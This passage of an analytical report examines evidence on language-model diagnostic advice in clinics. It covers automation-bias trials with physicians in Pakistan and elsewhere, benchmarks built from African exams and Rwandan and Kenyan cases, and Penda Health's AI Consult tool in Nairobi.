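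According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry record, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. The physicians were free to ignore the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it.

For each case, a physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

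| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The two rows are not independent evidence, because the first depends heavily on the second. MedPath's copy of the record gives 18 points for the best choice of most likely diagnosis and one point for a correct next step. An earlier plan, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave two points for each. Giving diagnosis more weight is reasonable, since a wrong diagnosis usually matters more than a missing test, but the gap might have been larger or smaller under the original weights.

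The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but the lack of good advice could also have lowered them. A physician who rejects a faulty recommendation and works out the case alone shows no automation bias, yet she will probably score lower than a colleague who received good advice, because she had less help. The 14-point gap therefore combines the harm done by misleading advice with the loss of good advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

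### The benefit of ordinary advice

The group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include physicians without AI. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and 58 physicians completed it, again after 20 hours of training. Half of the participants could use ChatGPT-4o and conventional resources, and the others could use only conventional resources. According to Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*, these included PubMed, a database of medical research, and Google with its AI summaries turned off.

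Physicians with the model scored 71.4% per case, and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Some physicians probably set aside correct advice or never asked for it, though the model may also have earned points by listing findings more thoroughly. But replacing the physicians with the model would have made some decisions worse. LUMS reports that the physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi said involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed.

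### How much faulty advice would cancel the benefit

Suppose that the whole 14-point loss in the faulty-advice trial came from the three cases with planted errors. Those were half of the cases, so the average loss on each was 28 points. If f is the share of advice that is faulty, the average benefit of having the tool is:

benefit in percentage points = 27.5 − 28 × f

If one recommendation in ten is faulty, the benefit is still 24.7 points. It falls to zero when f, the share of recommendations that are faulty, reaches 27.5 ÷ 28, or about 98%. Because of chance variation in the two trials, the true break-even share could be as low as about two thirds, or above 100%. A value above 100% would mean that even advice that was always faulty was slightly better than none.

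This result means that physicians with faulty advice did about as well as they would have with no advice, half a point worse on this estimate. If so, nearly all of the 14-point gap came from losing good advice and very little from being misled. The estimate is imprecise, however, with a 95% interval that runs from about 13 points worse to 12 points better than with no advice.

The calculation also assumes that the two trials are comparable, but their scores give good reason to doubt this. Physicians who received the model's ordinary advice scored 84.9% in the faulty-advice trial and 71.4% in the other, although the model and the length of training were the same. The faulty-advice trial may have had easier cases or more generous scoring. In either case, physicians without AI would probably have scored well above 42.6% in that trial, so the tool would have had less room to improve their scores.

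American trials show how much this matters. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 American physicians, who scored 75% without it. Their gain was 9.8 points when the AI gave its opinion first and 6.8 points when the physicians gave theirs first. An earlier American trial of GPT-4 found a gain of only 2 points, with an interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. If each faulty recommendation still cost 28 points compared with a sound one, the benefit would vanish much sooner:

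| Benefit of ordinary advice over none | Trial | Faulty share at which the benefit vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5 points | Pakistan | 98% |
| 9.8 points | United States, AI's opinion first | 35% |
| 6.8 points | United States, physician's opinion first | 24% |
| 2 points | United States, earlier trial | 7% |

The better clinicians perform without the tool, the less faulty advice it takes to make the tool useless to them. A tool that makes the same mistakes everywhere could therefore be worth having in a clinic staffed by inexperienced generalists and do harm in a teaching hospital.

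None of these percentages is an acceptable error rate. The score treats a missed heart attack like any other wrong diagnosis, so a tool could raise the average score while causing a few deaths. ChatGPT's ordinary advice also contained some errors, which already reduced the measured benefit, so f counts only additional faulty advice.

The formula also assumes that physicians would consult the tool just as often if it were wrong more often. They might, because *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians can be slow to learn from results. In the first experiment, 105 physicians recruited online each decided whether to give a drug to 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever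 their label. The physicians saw each result immediately, yet they generally went on trusting the labels. In a second experiment, physicians also failed to realise that the drug had no effect.

These physicians had only the labels to go on for each patient, which made the labels more tempting to use. But they also got far better feedback than most clinics do, since they saw every patient's outcome immediately.

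### What written cases leave out

A written case gives the physician findings that someone else has collected. In a clinic, she has to decide what to ask and examine, and wrong advice can influence those choices. If the software suggests pneumonia, she may listen to the chest but not press on the abdomen, and so miss the tenderness that would have pointed to appendicitis. A written case would include that finding whatever the software suggested. Because the Pakistani trial used written cases, it may understate how badly faulty advice can mislead physicians in a clinic.

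The physicians also had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, several times as long as doctors in Pinggu spent on a visit. With less time, they might have checked the advice less carefully, or not opened it at all.

A pharmacist who questions the drug or a senior doctor who notices the wrong diagnosis on a ward round could reduce the harm, but a clinician working alone in a village has neither. Nobody could be hurt in the trial, so the physicians may have taken less care than they would in practice. A real patient who gets worse may also come back and give the clinician a second chance, though one who lives far away may not.

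Evidence from practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of software that reads heart tracings. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, even though they had the tracing to check it against. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

A newer trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a program to distinguish notes by physicians who had received the chatbot's help from notes by those who had not, and it did little better than guessing. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong, because a few accepted errors could easily go undetected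 among thousands of ordinary notes.

### The same problem in richer countries

Physicians in rich countries also follow wrong advice. In Jabbour's experiment, deliberately biased models made American hospital clinicians 11.3 points less accurate than when they worked alone. This experiment measures the harm from misleading advice more directly than the Pakistani trial does, because it compares biased AI with no AI. The corresponding estimate for Pakistan is half a point, which is too uncertain to show that physicians there are harder to mislead but gives no reason to think they are easier to mislead.

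*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that was closer to a real consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient and had to ask the right questions to obtain the relevant findings. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

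The errors in this study were the assistant's own, not planted by the researchers. When doctors worked without the assistant, it still ran in the background, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistakes independently. Doctors' diagnoses matched the assistant's wrong suggestions in 55.8% of cases when the suggestions were visible and 38.8% when they were hidden. More than two thirds of the apparent acceptance might therefore have happened anyway. The 17-point difference suggests some automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. One of the researchers worked for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

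Experience gives some protection against faulty advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
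|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so their ordinary results would not have shown who was most at risk. Even very experienced readers rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The same pattern may explain why non-specialists changed their minds much more often than breast specialists after seeing Watson's advice.

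People at the start of their training may benefit most from AI advice and also be most at risk from it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a chatbot helped the weakest American medical students most, but the students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

Automation bias therefore also occurs outside low-resource settings. Those settings differ in how likely somebody else is to catch an error and in how much benefit a clinic would lose by not using the tool. The Pakistani trial tested neither difference directly, because its physicians worked on written cases with reference sources at hand.

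### Tests of remedies

Clinicians might be less likely to adopt an AI's mistakes if they are asked to commit to their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders. Physicians who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

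The AI's advice contained no deliberate errors, and its opinions scored at least as well as the physicians' final answers, so anything that made physicians hold on to their own views was likely to lower their scores. This result therefore doesn't show that asking for the physician's opinion first is a bad idea. A safety test would need to repeat the comparison with wrong advice.

In the trial's physician-first group, participants pasted their answers into the AI together with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that the answers influenced its analysis. A clinician who receives her own mistake back as a second opinion will be more confident in it. Software could avoid this by getting the model's opinion before sending it the clinician's.

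Another remedy is to show physicians how reliable the advice is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 trained physicians in two groups and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received faulty advice in three of six cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light. The rating was an average across three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

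If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, it was about 15 points per case, or roughly half of the 28-point loss in the first trial. This is a loose comparison because the models and physicians were different. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating together, so we can't tell which one helped.

The signals would probably work less well outside the experiment. The researchers had inserted the errors, and another good language model could often detect a recommendation that did not fit the case. When a language model makes its own mistake, three others trained on similar text may make the same one and show a green light. This is especially likely when they all lack local knowledge, such as which antibiotics no longer work in Lahore. The clinic would also have to pay for three more models and have a connection fast enough to use them.

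Half of the advice in the trial was faulty, which favours any remedy that makes physicians more suspicious. Suppose, with invented figures, that the signals raised scores by 18.2 points on faulty cases but lowered them by 3 points on sound ones, because physicians rejected some good advice. The average gain would be 7.6 points, as in the trial. If only one recommendation in ten were faulty, the same signals would lower the average score by about 0.9 points:

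0.1 × 18.2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.9

Pharmacists who saw an AI's uncertainty became more likely to reject its correct advice. Before adopting uncertainty signals, a health service would need to know how they affect clinicians' responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, and estimate how often its own tool is wrong. It could then calculate whether the signals would help its patients.

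## Testing language models on questions from Rwandan and Kenyan clinics

A health service needs to test a language model on questions from its own clinics to estimate how often the model would be wrong there. Many published scores come from questions written for American medical students. Since 2024, researchers have also built test sets from African medical exams and from cases described by health workers in Rwanda and Kenya. Language models did well on these tests and usually scored higher than local clinicians. But most of those scores are doctors' ratings, which can be a poor measure of whether an answer is correct.

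### What an American exam leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed method of scoring the answers. MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from the American licensing exam. Like the written cases in the Pakistani trials, each question supplies the patient's findings, and it also includes the right answer among the options. A nurse in a clinic isn't given the findings or a list of possible answers. PATH's *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care* mentions that Kenyan nurses have to decide which laboratory test to order when working alone, and when to refer a patient with overlapping symptoms.

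The right answer can also differ between countries. If a two-year-old has a fever and no other signs, Tanzanian guidelines require a malaria test, but an American student who ordered one would usually be wrong unless the child had travelled. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) give other examples in *AfriMed-QA*. The age at which children receive the HPV vaccine may depend on when health workers can reach them, and cancer treatment may have to start at a later stage because patients seek care later.

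### How researchers built the local tests

For AfriMed-QA, Olatunji and colleagues collected exam questions from professors at African medical schools. They also paid trainees, clinicians and members of the public to write questions, and told the clinicians to use only African sources.

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) started with questions from Rwandan community health workers, who have only narrow medical training. The workers recorded typical cases in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and said what they wanted to ask a clinician. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) used written cases from Kenyan nurses.

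| | AfriMed-QA | Rwanda | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the questions | 621 contributors, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Ghana | 101 community health workers in four districts | 145 nurses in three counties |
| Language | English | Kinyarwanda and English | English |
| Questions | 15,275, including 3,910 expert multiple-choice questions | 5,609, of which 506 have scores | 5,107, of which 507 were sampled |
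| Models | 30, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 | Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Meditron-70B | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3, DeepSeek R1, MedGemma |
| Human comparison | Clinicians' answers to some questions | 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses | 51 doctors, over half with less than a year's experience |
| Scoring | Answer key for multiple choice, blind ratings for a sample | Six senior doctors, 1 to 5 on 11 criteria | Six family physicians, 1 to 5 on 11 criteria |

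Another method is to build test questions from national guidelines. In *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) gave a Gemini model extracts from Kenya's guidelines and had it write cases and questions in English and Swahili. Kenyan physicians then refined them. Graders can check answers against the guidelines instead of relying on memory. However, cases written this way are likely to fit the guidelines more neatly than real patients do.

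### The gap on African exam questions

AfriMed-QA allows a direct comparison with the American exam. These are the shares of questions that some of the models answered correctly:

| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA expert questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3 405B | 80.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.1% | 64.5% |
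| OpenBioLLM 70B | 58.6% | 66.6% |

Olatunji and colleagues suggest that local variations are harder for models trained mainly on Western medical data. This is plausible, but it does not explain why several weaker models did at least as well on the African questions as on MedQA. The stronger models may have had an advantage on MedQA, which has been public since 2020, if their training data included its questions. A guess is also less likely to be right on the African questions, most of which have five options rather than MedQA's four, but that would lower GPT-4o's score by less than one point.

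The gap also varied by country. GPT-4o answered 87% of the Kenyan expert questions correctly, 85% of the Malawian, 82% of the Ghanaian, 73% of the Nigerian and 70% of the South African. Its Kenyan score is about the same as its American score. The South African score comes from only 54 questions, all about children's medicine, a weak subject for these models. Nigeria supplied 37% of the expert questions, including most of those on pathology, another weak subject. The mix of subjects may therefore explain much of the gap, so a Kenyan clinic can't reliably estimate a model's accuracy by subtracting nine points from its American score.

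Mentioning Africa doesn't make a question local either. Trainees wrote most of the questions that named African places, which may be why the models did better on them than on the expert questions. In one sample question, the model must name the disease that *Trypanosoma brucei* causes when tsetse flies spread it. The answer, sleeping sickness, is the same in every country, so the question doesn't test whether a model can say how an African clinic should treat a patient.

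### A question from a Rwandan health worker

One Rwandan question was about a 52-year-old woman who weighed 38 kilograms. She had been speaking loudly during discussions commemorating the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The health worker thought she was traumatised, had taken her to a quiet place, and asked how else to help.

The clinician replied that the woman might have post-traumatic stress disorder and needed a psychiatrist, who could offer drugs and psychotherapy. Gemini 2 recommended giving her water, guiding her through slow breathing, and letting her talk without asking about the genocide. Its answer also included a note that someone of her weight might be short of food, a suggested referral to a health centre or hospital, and a question about what services were available nearby.

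A good answer requires understanding what the commemorations can bring back and knowing what care the woman can reach. Gemini's answer showed a better understanding of the commemorations and gave the worker something to do immediately, but it listed kinds of service without saying which of them existed. A local clinician could have named the nearest one, though this clinician didn't. Neither answer advised asking whether the woman had thought of harming herself. A grader comparing the two could easily prefer Gemini's and overlook what was missing from both.

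### Models against local clinicians

Across all 11 criteria, Gemini 2's English answers scored an average of 4.56 out of 5, compared with 4.53 for GPT-4o, 4.49 for o3-mini, 4.16 for DeepSeek R1 and 3.99 for Meditron, an open medical model. Gemini 2 scored on average 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. The practitioners did well at avoiding irrelevant content (4.02) but badly at including everything important (3.38).

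Mwaniki and colleagues found larger differences in Kenya:

| Criterion | Doctors | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Accurate, expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Unlikely to cause harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| No unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

These doctors were mostly beginners, but beginners often advise nurses in Kenyan public clinics, so the comparison is relevant. The researchers also removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors, which should have raised the doctors' scores. But the doctors wrote by hand, usually for 10 to 15 minutes per case, and would naturally write less than a model. Comparison with experienced family physicians would have been a harder test for the models.

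The instructions may also have helped the models. The researchers told each model that it was a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and should use local guidelines and give advice suited to a community nurse. The graders scored answers on both criteria, which the doctors hadn't been told. For attention to local culture and resources, o3 scored 4.86 and the doctors 4.33. In AfriMed-QA, members of the public gave the models only 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5 for reflecting the African context, though many of their questions may not have needed local content. Even so, a clinic should not assume that a model will give locally suitable advice without being instructed to.

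### English and Kinyarwanda

Rutunda and colleagues had 401 of the scored questions graded in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda. Four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda but still scored above the clinicians, while Meditron's answers were unusable. That drop was smaller than the 0.40-point difference between Gemini 2 and DeepSeek R1 in English, so the choice of model mattered more than the language.

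The loss would probably be larger for a health worker speaking into a phone, because linguists had listened to the recordings and corrected the automatic transcripts before the models received them. In ordinary use, without those corrections, the software might get a child's age or the name of a drug wrong, and the model would answer a different question.

A clinic could also translate the question into English first. This has become more practical, since the linguists left 96% of GPT-4o's translations unchanged, compared with only 21% of the first translation program's 2,784. But translating would still add a delay and another chance of error to recover a small loss. Cost hardly matters, since an answer cost $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, compared with $5.43 from a general practitioner.

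The Kenyan study used only English, the language in which Kenyan nurses train and keep records, so its scores do not measure how well the models would handle Swahili. Models may do worse in languages with less written text to learn from.

### Whether the graders were right

Open questions have no answer key, so doctors judge the answers. If an antibiotic no longer works in a district, but the doctor and the model both learned that it does, the doctor will mark the wrong advice as correct. A second grader helps only if that grader doesn't share the mistake. The Rwandan graders needed at least three years' clinical experience, while the general practitioners they graded had two to five, so some graders may not have known much more than the practitioners. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which graders could not agree, and these may have been among the hardest.

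AfriMed-QA offers a rough check on the graders because some models answered both multiple-choice questions with a key and short questions that clinicians rated:

| Source of the answers | Expert multiple-choice questions correct | Clinicians' rating of short answers for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 4.64 |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 4.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.3% | 4.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 48–51%, depending on version | 4.75 |
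| Llama 3 8B | 47.2% | 4.27 |
| Humans | not applicable | 4.44 |

Clinicians rated Mistral 7B's short answers as the most correct, although it got about half of the multiple-choice questions wrong. The short questions may have been easier. Each model also received fewer than 200 ratings, so the small differences between models could be due to chance and can't show which one has more medical knowledge.

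Rutunda and colleagues suspect that their graders favoured the models' structured, comprehensive answers over the clinicians' brief ones. The Kenyan graders did not know who had written each answer, but they could probably guess from the style. A thorough answer is often more useful, but it can also make a wrong dose more convincing.

As in the Pakistani trials, an average can also hide rare, dangerous errors. If a model scores 5 on 98 answers and 1 on two dangerous answers, its average is 4.92. A clinician who scores 4 on all 100 has a lower average but may be safer.

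If a model gave no dangerous answers to 506 questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit is about 3 ÷ n when an event never occurs in n cases. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, so if each asked one question a day, a rate of 0.6% would mean roughly 360 dangerous answers a day.

Language models' answers should be compared with the advice that health workers get now, which also contains errors. In AfriMed-QA, clinicians saw some possibility of harm in 2.7% of their ratings of human answers to multiple-choice questions and 1.2% of their ratings of GPT-4o's answers. Such figures are more useful to a health service than an average score, if the graders can recognise harm.

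### Newer models and leaked questions

Developers have replaced most of these models. The Kenyan team collected its answers in July and August 2025, and the Rwandan study used slightly older models. There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models on either set. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists later scores on AfriMed-QA's multiple-choice questions, from 67.2% to 85.7%. Scores aren't comparable when the selection of questions or the instructions differ, so the top score may not show progress over GPT-4o, which scored 79.3% in one comparison and 85.0% in a separate one where Olatunji and colleagues asked for answers without explanations.

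A newer model's higher score might also come from having the questions in its training data. *KGARevion* (2024) argues that its language model could not have learned AfriMed-QA's answers, because the questions came from health systems whose data are not online and the model's training ended before the question set was released. The second reason is stronger, but it does not apply to models trained after the release.

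The Rwandan researchers published 524 questions and gave the full set to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which keeps it in a secure system. About 4,900 unpublished questions with clinicians' answers could therefore be used to test models that were not trained on them. The centre would have to run the model on its own computers or get the developer to agree not to train on the questions, because sending them to a company's model discloses them to the company.

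A health ministry can afford to retest models. At the Rwandan rate of $9.17 per question for each doctor, two doctors could grade a new model's answers to 524 questions for about $9,600. They would have to repeat the test after each update, as with tuberculosis software.

A clinic does not necessarily need the newest or largest model. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes a fairly small model trained on Brazil's national clinical guidelines. It scored 86.3% on questions about them, higher than the leading general models. This shows that a model can learn a country's rules, but not that it will recognise which rule applies to a patient.

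### From tidy questions to patients

The Rwandan and Kenyan questions are tidier than those health workers would send in daily use. The Rwandan health workers had a day's training in how to describe a case, and nurses rejected 21% of their recordings because they lacked necessary information, did not follow the format or were hard to hear. In daily use, a model would have to answer questions like the rejected ones or identify and request the missing information. The tests allowed only one question and one answer, so they could not measure how well a model does this. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models diagnosed more accurately when given comprehensive information, but did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking.

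A good score also doesn't show what a person will do with the advice. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which members of the public worked through written cases with chatbots, and conclude that chatbots are not yet ready to replace doctors. Clinicians have more knowledge to judge an answer, but the medical education site ReachMD reports that in a trial at 16 Kenyan facilities, treatment failed about as often with a language model's help (2.2%) as without it (2.0%). In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) set out a plan to study the models with community health workers in the field in Rwanda.

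## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care

The fullest evidence on whether clinicians act on a language model's advice, and whether their patients recover, comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics receive about 400,000 visits a year, and clinical officers see most of the patients. Since February 2024 these clinicians have had a tool called AI Consult, which sends their notes to one of OpenAI's language models and shows them its comments. Researchers have studied how often clinicians used the tool, how safe its advice was, whether clinicians made fewer mistakes with it, and whether patients did better.

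AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that Penda did not train further on Kenyan patients. Instead, the software sends the model written instructions, called a prompt, along with the patient's details but not their name. In the later version, the prompt describes the diseases common in Kenya and Penda's own procedures, summarises relevant guidelines and gives examples of good answers (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

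Penda can correct a prompt more easily than it could retrain a model, and anyone who has the prompt can read it. But they can't tell from the prompt what the model will advise for a particular patient, whereas they could from ePOCT+'s rules. According to Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Penda's team found that overly detailed prompts made the model's answers narrower and less accurate.

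### Why the tool stopped waiting for a click

To use the first version of AI Consult, a clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose the kind of answer she wanted. Obong'o and colleagues examined 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024, and interviewed Penda's staff. The share of visits in which clinicians used the tool rose from 4% to 47% in eight months. Some clinicians had at first feared that it would replace them, but said that training and help from colleagues had changed their minds.

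A rate of 47% is high for a new tool that takes extra work, but clinicians still did not consult it in more than half of visits. They tended to use it when a case seemed difficult or they wanted a second opinion. Asking for help only in these cases saves time, but it fails when a clinician has overlooked something, because the case then seems easy. Obong'o and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is likely to limit the use of any tool that clinicians have to ask for help.

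NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which a clinician would probably not have asked the tool for help. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The later version of AI Consult, which checks notes automatically, showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert was useful partly because she could check it herself with a stethoscope.

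Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025. The model now checks the notes whenever the clinician finishes an important part, such as the diagnosis or the drug list. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing, though she can still leave her decision unchanged.

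Korom and colleagues describe problems that the team found only when clinicians tried the tool. The team first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also showed too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so the team rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. The team also preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer before answering, because it was faster.

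The automatic alerts had little effect at first. In the early weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the software showed clinicians its alerts. Penda's managers then coached clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how she ranked against her peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed near 40% among the others. Management therefore contributed much of the change, along with the software. The ranking also gave clinicians a reason to clear a red alert even when they thought it was wrong.

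### Short answers and second opinions

The first version offered a long answer, with several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, gaps in the examination, tests and treatment. It also offered a short answer of at most one paragraph on what to do next. Clinicians chose the short answer in 61% of their 75,519 requests, a treatment plan in 23% and the long answer in 15%. Some used the long answer only for complex cases or for learning.

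This preference fits what clinicians in Pinggu did when they had too many warnings to read, but it does not show that short answers are safer. A clinician can act on a short answer quickly, but if the advice is wrong, she has less reasoning to check for the mistake. Nobody compared how often Penda's clinicians caught errors in long and short answers.

Thirteen of the staff said AI Consult saved time they would otherwise have spent getting second opinions. One said clinicians used to walk from room to room to consult a colleague. But a colleague in the next room can examine the patient and knows which drugs are in stock. If clinicians stop asking colleagues, they lose one of their few ways of checking the tool.

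The staff also noticed that the model lacked some local information. It sometimes recommended drugs that were not available in Kenya, or tests that clinics like theirs rarely do. Its advice on fluids for dehydrated patients could differ from the Kenyan protocol, and it misidentified Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, as an antibiotic.

### Advice that followed guidelines and was still harmful

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. In these visits, clinicians had asked the first version of AI Consult for a long answer, which they used less often than the short one. The reviewers judged that 99% of the answers fully or mostly followed local guidelines, but found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8%.

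Both figures can be right, because an answer that follows the guidelines overall may still include one unsuitable drug. The guideline test failed 14 answers, but 115 contained something harmful, so a health service that checked only for agreement with guidelines would have missed at least 101 harmful answers. The most common problems were unsuitable drugs (54 answers) and failure to mention an important possible diagnosis (37).

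The reviewers also found invented or inaccurate statements in 50 answers. In one, the model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". In another, it treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal. Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is thinner and healthy people have somewhat less oxygen in their blood. Price predicted this kind of error, in which a reading is normal locally but not in the places that most medical texts describe. A clinician in Nairobi would probably recognise the mistake, and Penda could mention the altitude in the prompt, but only after somebody had noticed the problem.

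Harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. The tool also helped clinicians remove a risk from their first notes in 67 other visits and reduce one in 51, so it helped in more visits than it harmed. But by the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations and only 22% of the beneficial ones. In 362 visits, they kept to a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

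Clinicians' reluctance to change their notes may explain much of this pattern, which looks like the reverse of appropriate reliance. They made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of visits. The researchers later audited the cases that reviewers had called major safety concerns. In most of them, the model had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. If a clinician leaves her notes unchanged, they will contain any mistake the model endorsed but none of its corrections. A clinician who ignored every answer could therefore seem to accept bad advice and reject good advice.

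The number of harmful answers is also uncertain. Most records had only one reviewer, and one doctor raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Penda's follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice. The reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' first notes, compared with 7.8% of the model's answers, although some clinicians may not have finished writing when they clicked the button.

### Fewer errors in the notes

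Korom and colleagues tested the automatic version at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Once Penda had started coaching, the results were:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
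|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the doctors found a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and a treatment error in about 49%, compared with 57%. The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two doctors rating the same treatment was 0.22. Random disagreement of this kind makes a real difference look smaller, so it casts more doubt on the size of the improvement than on its direction.

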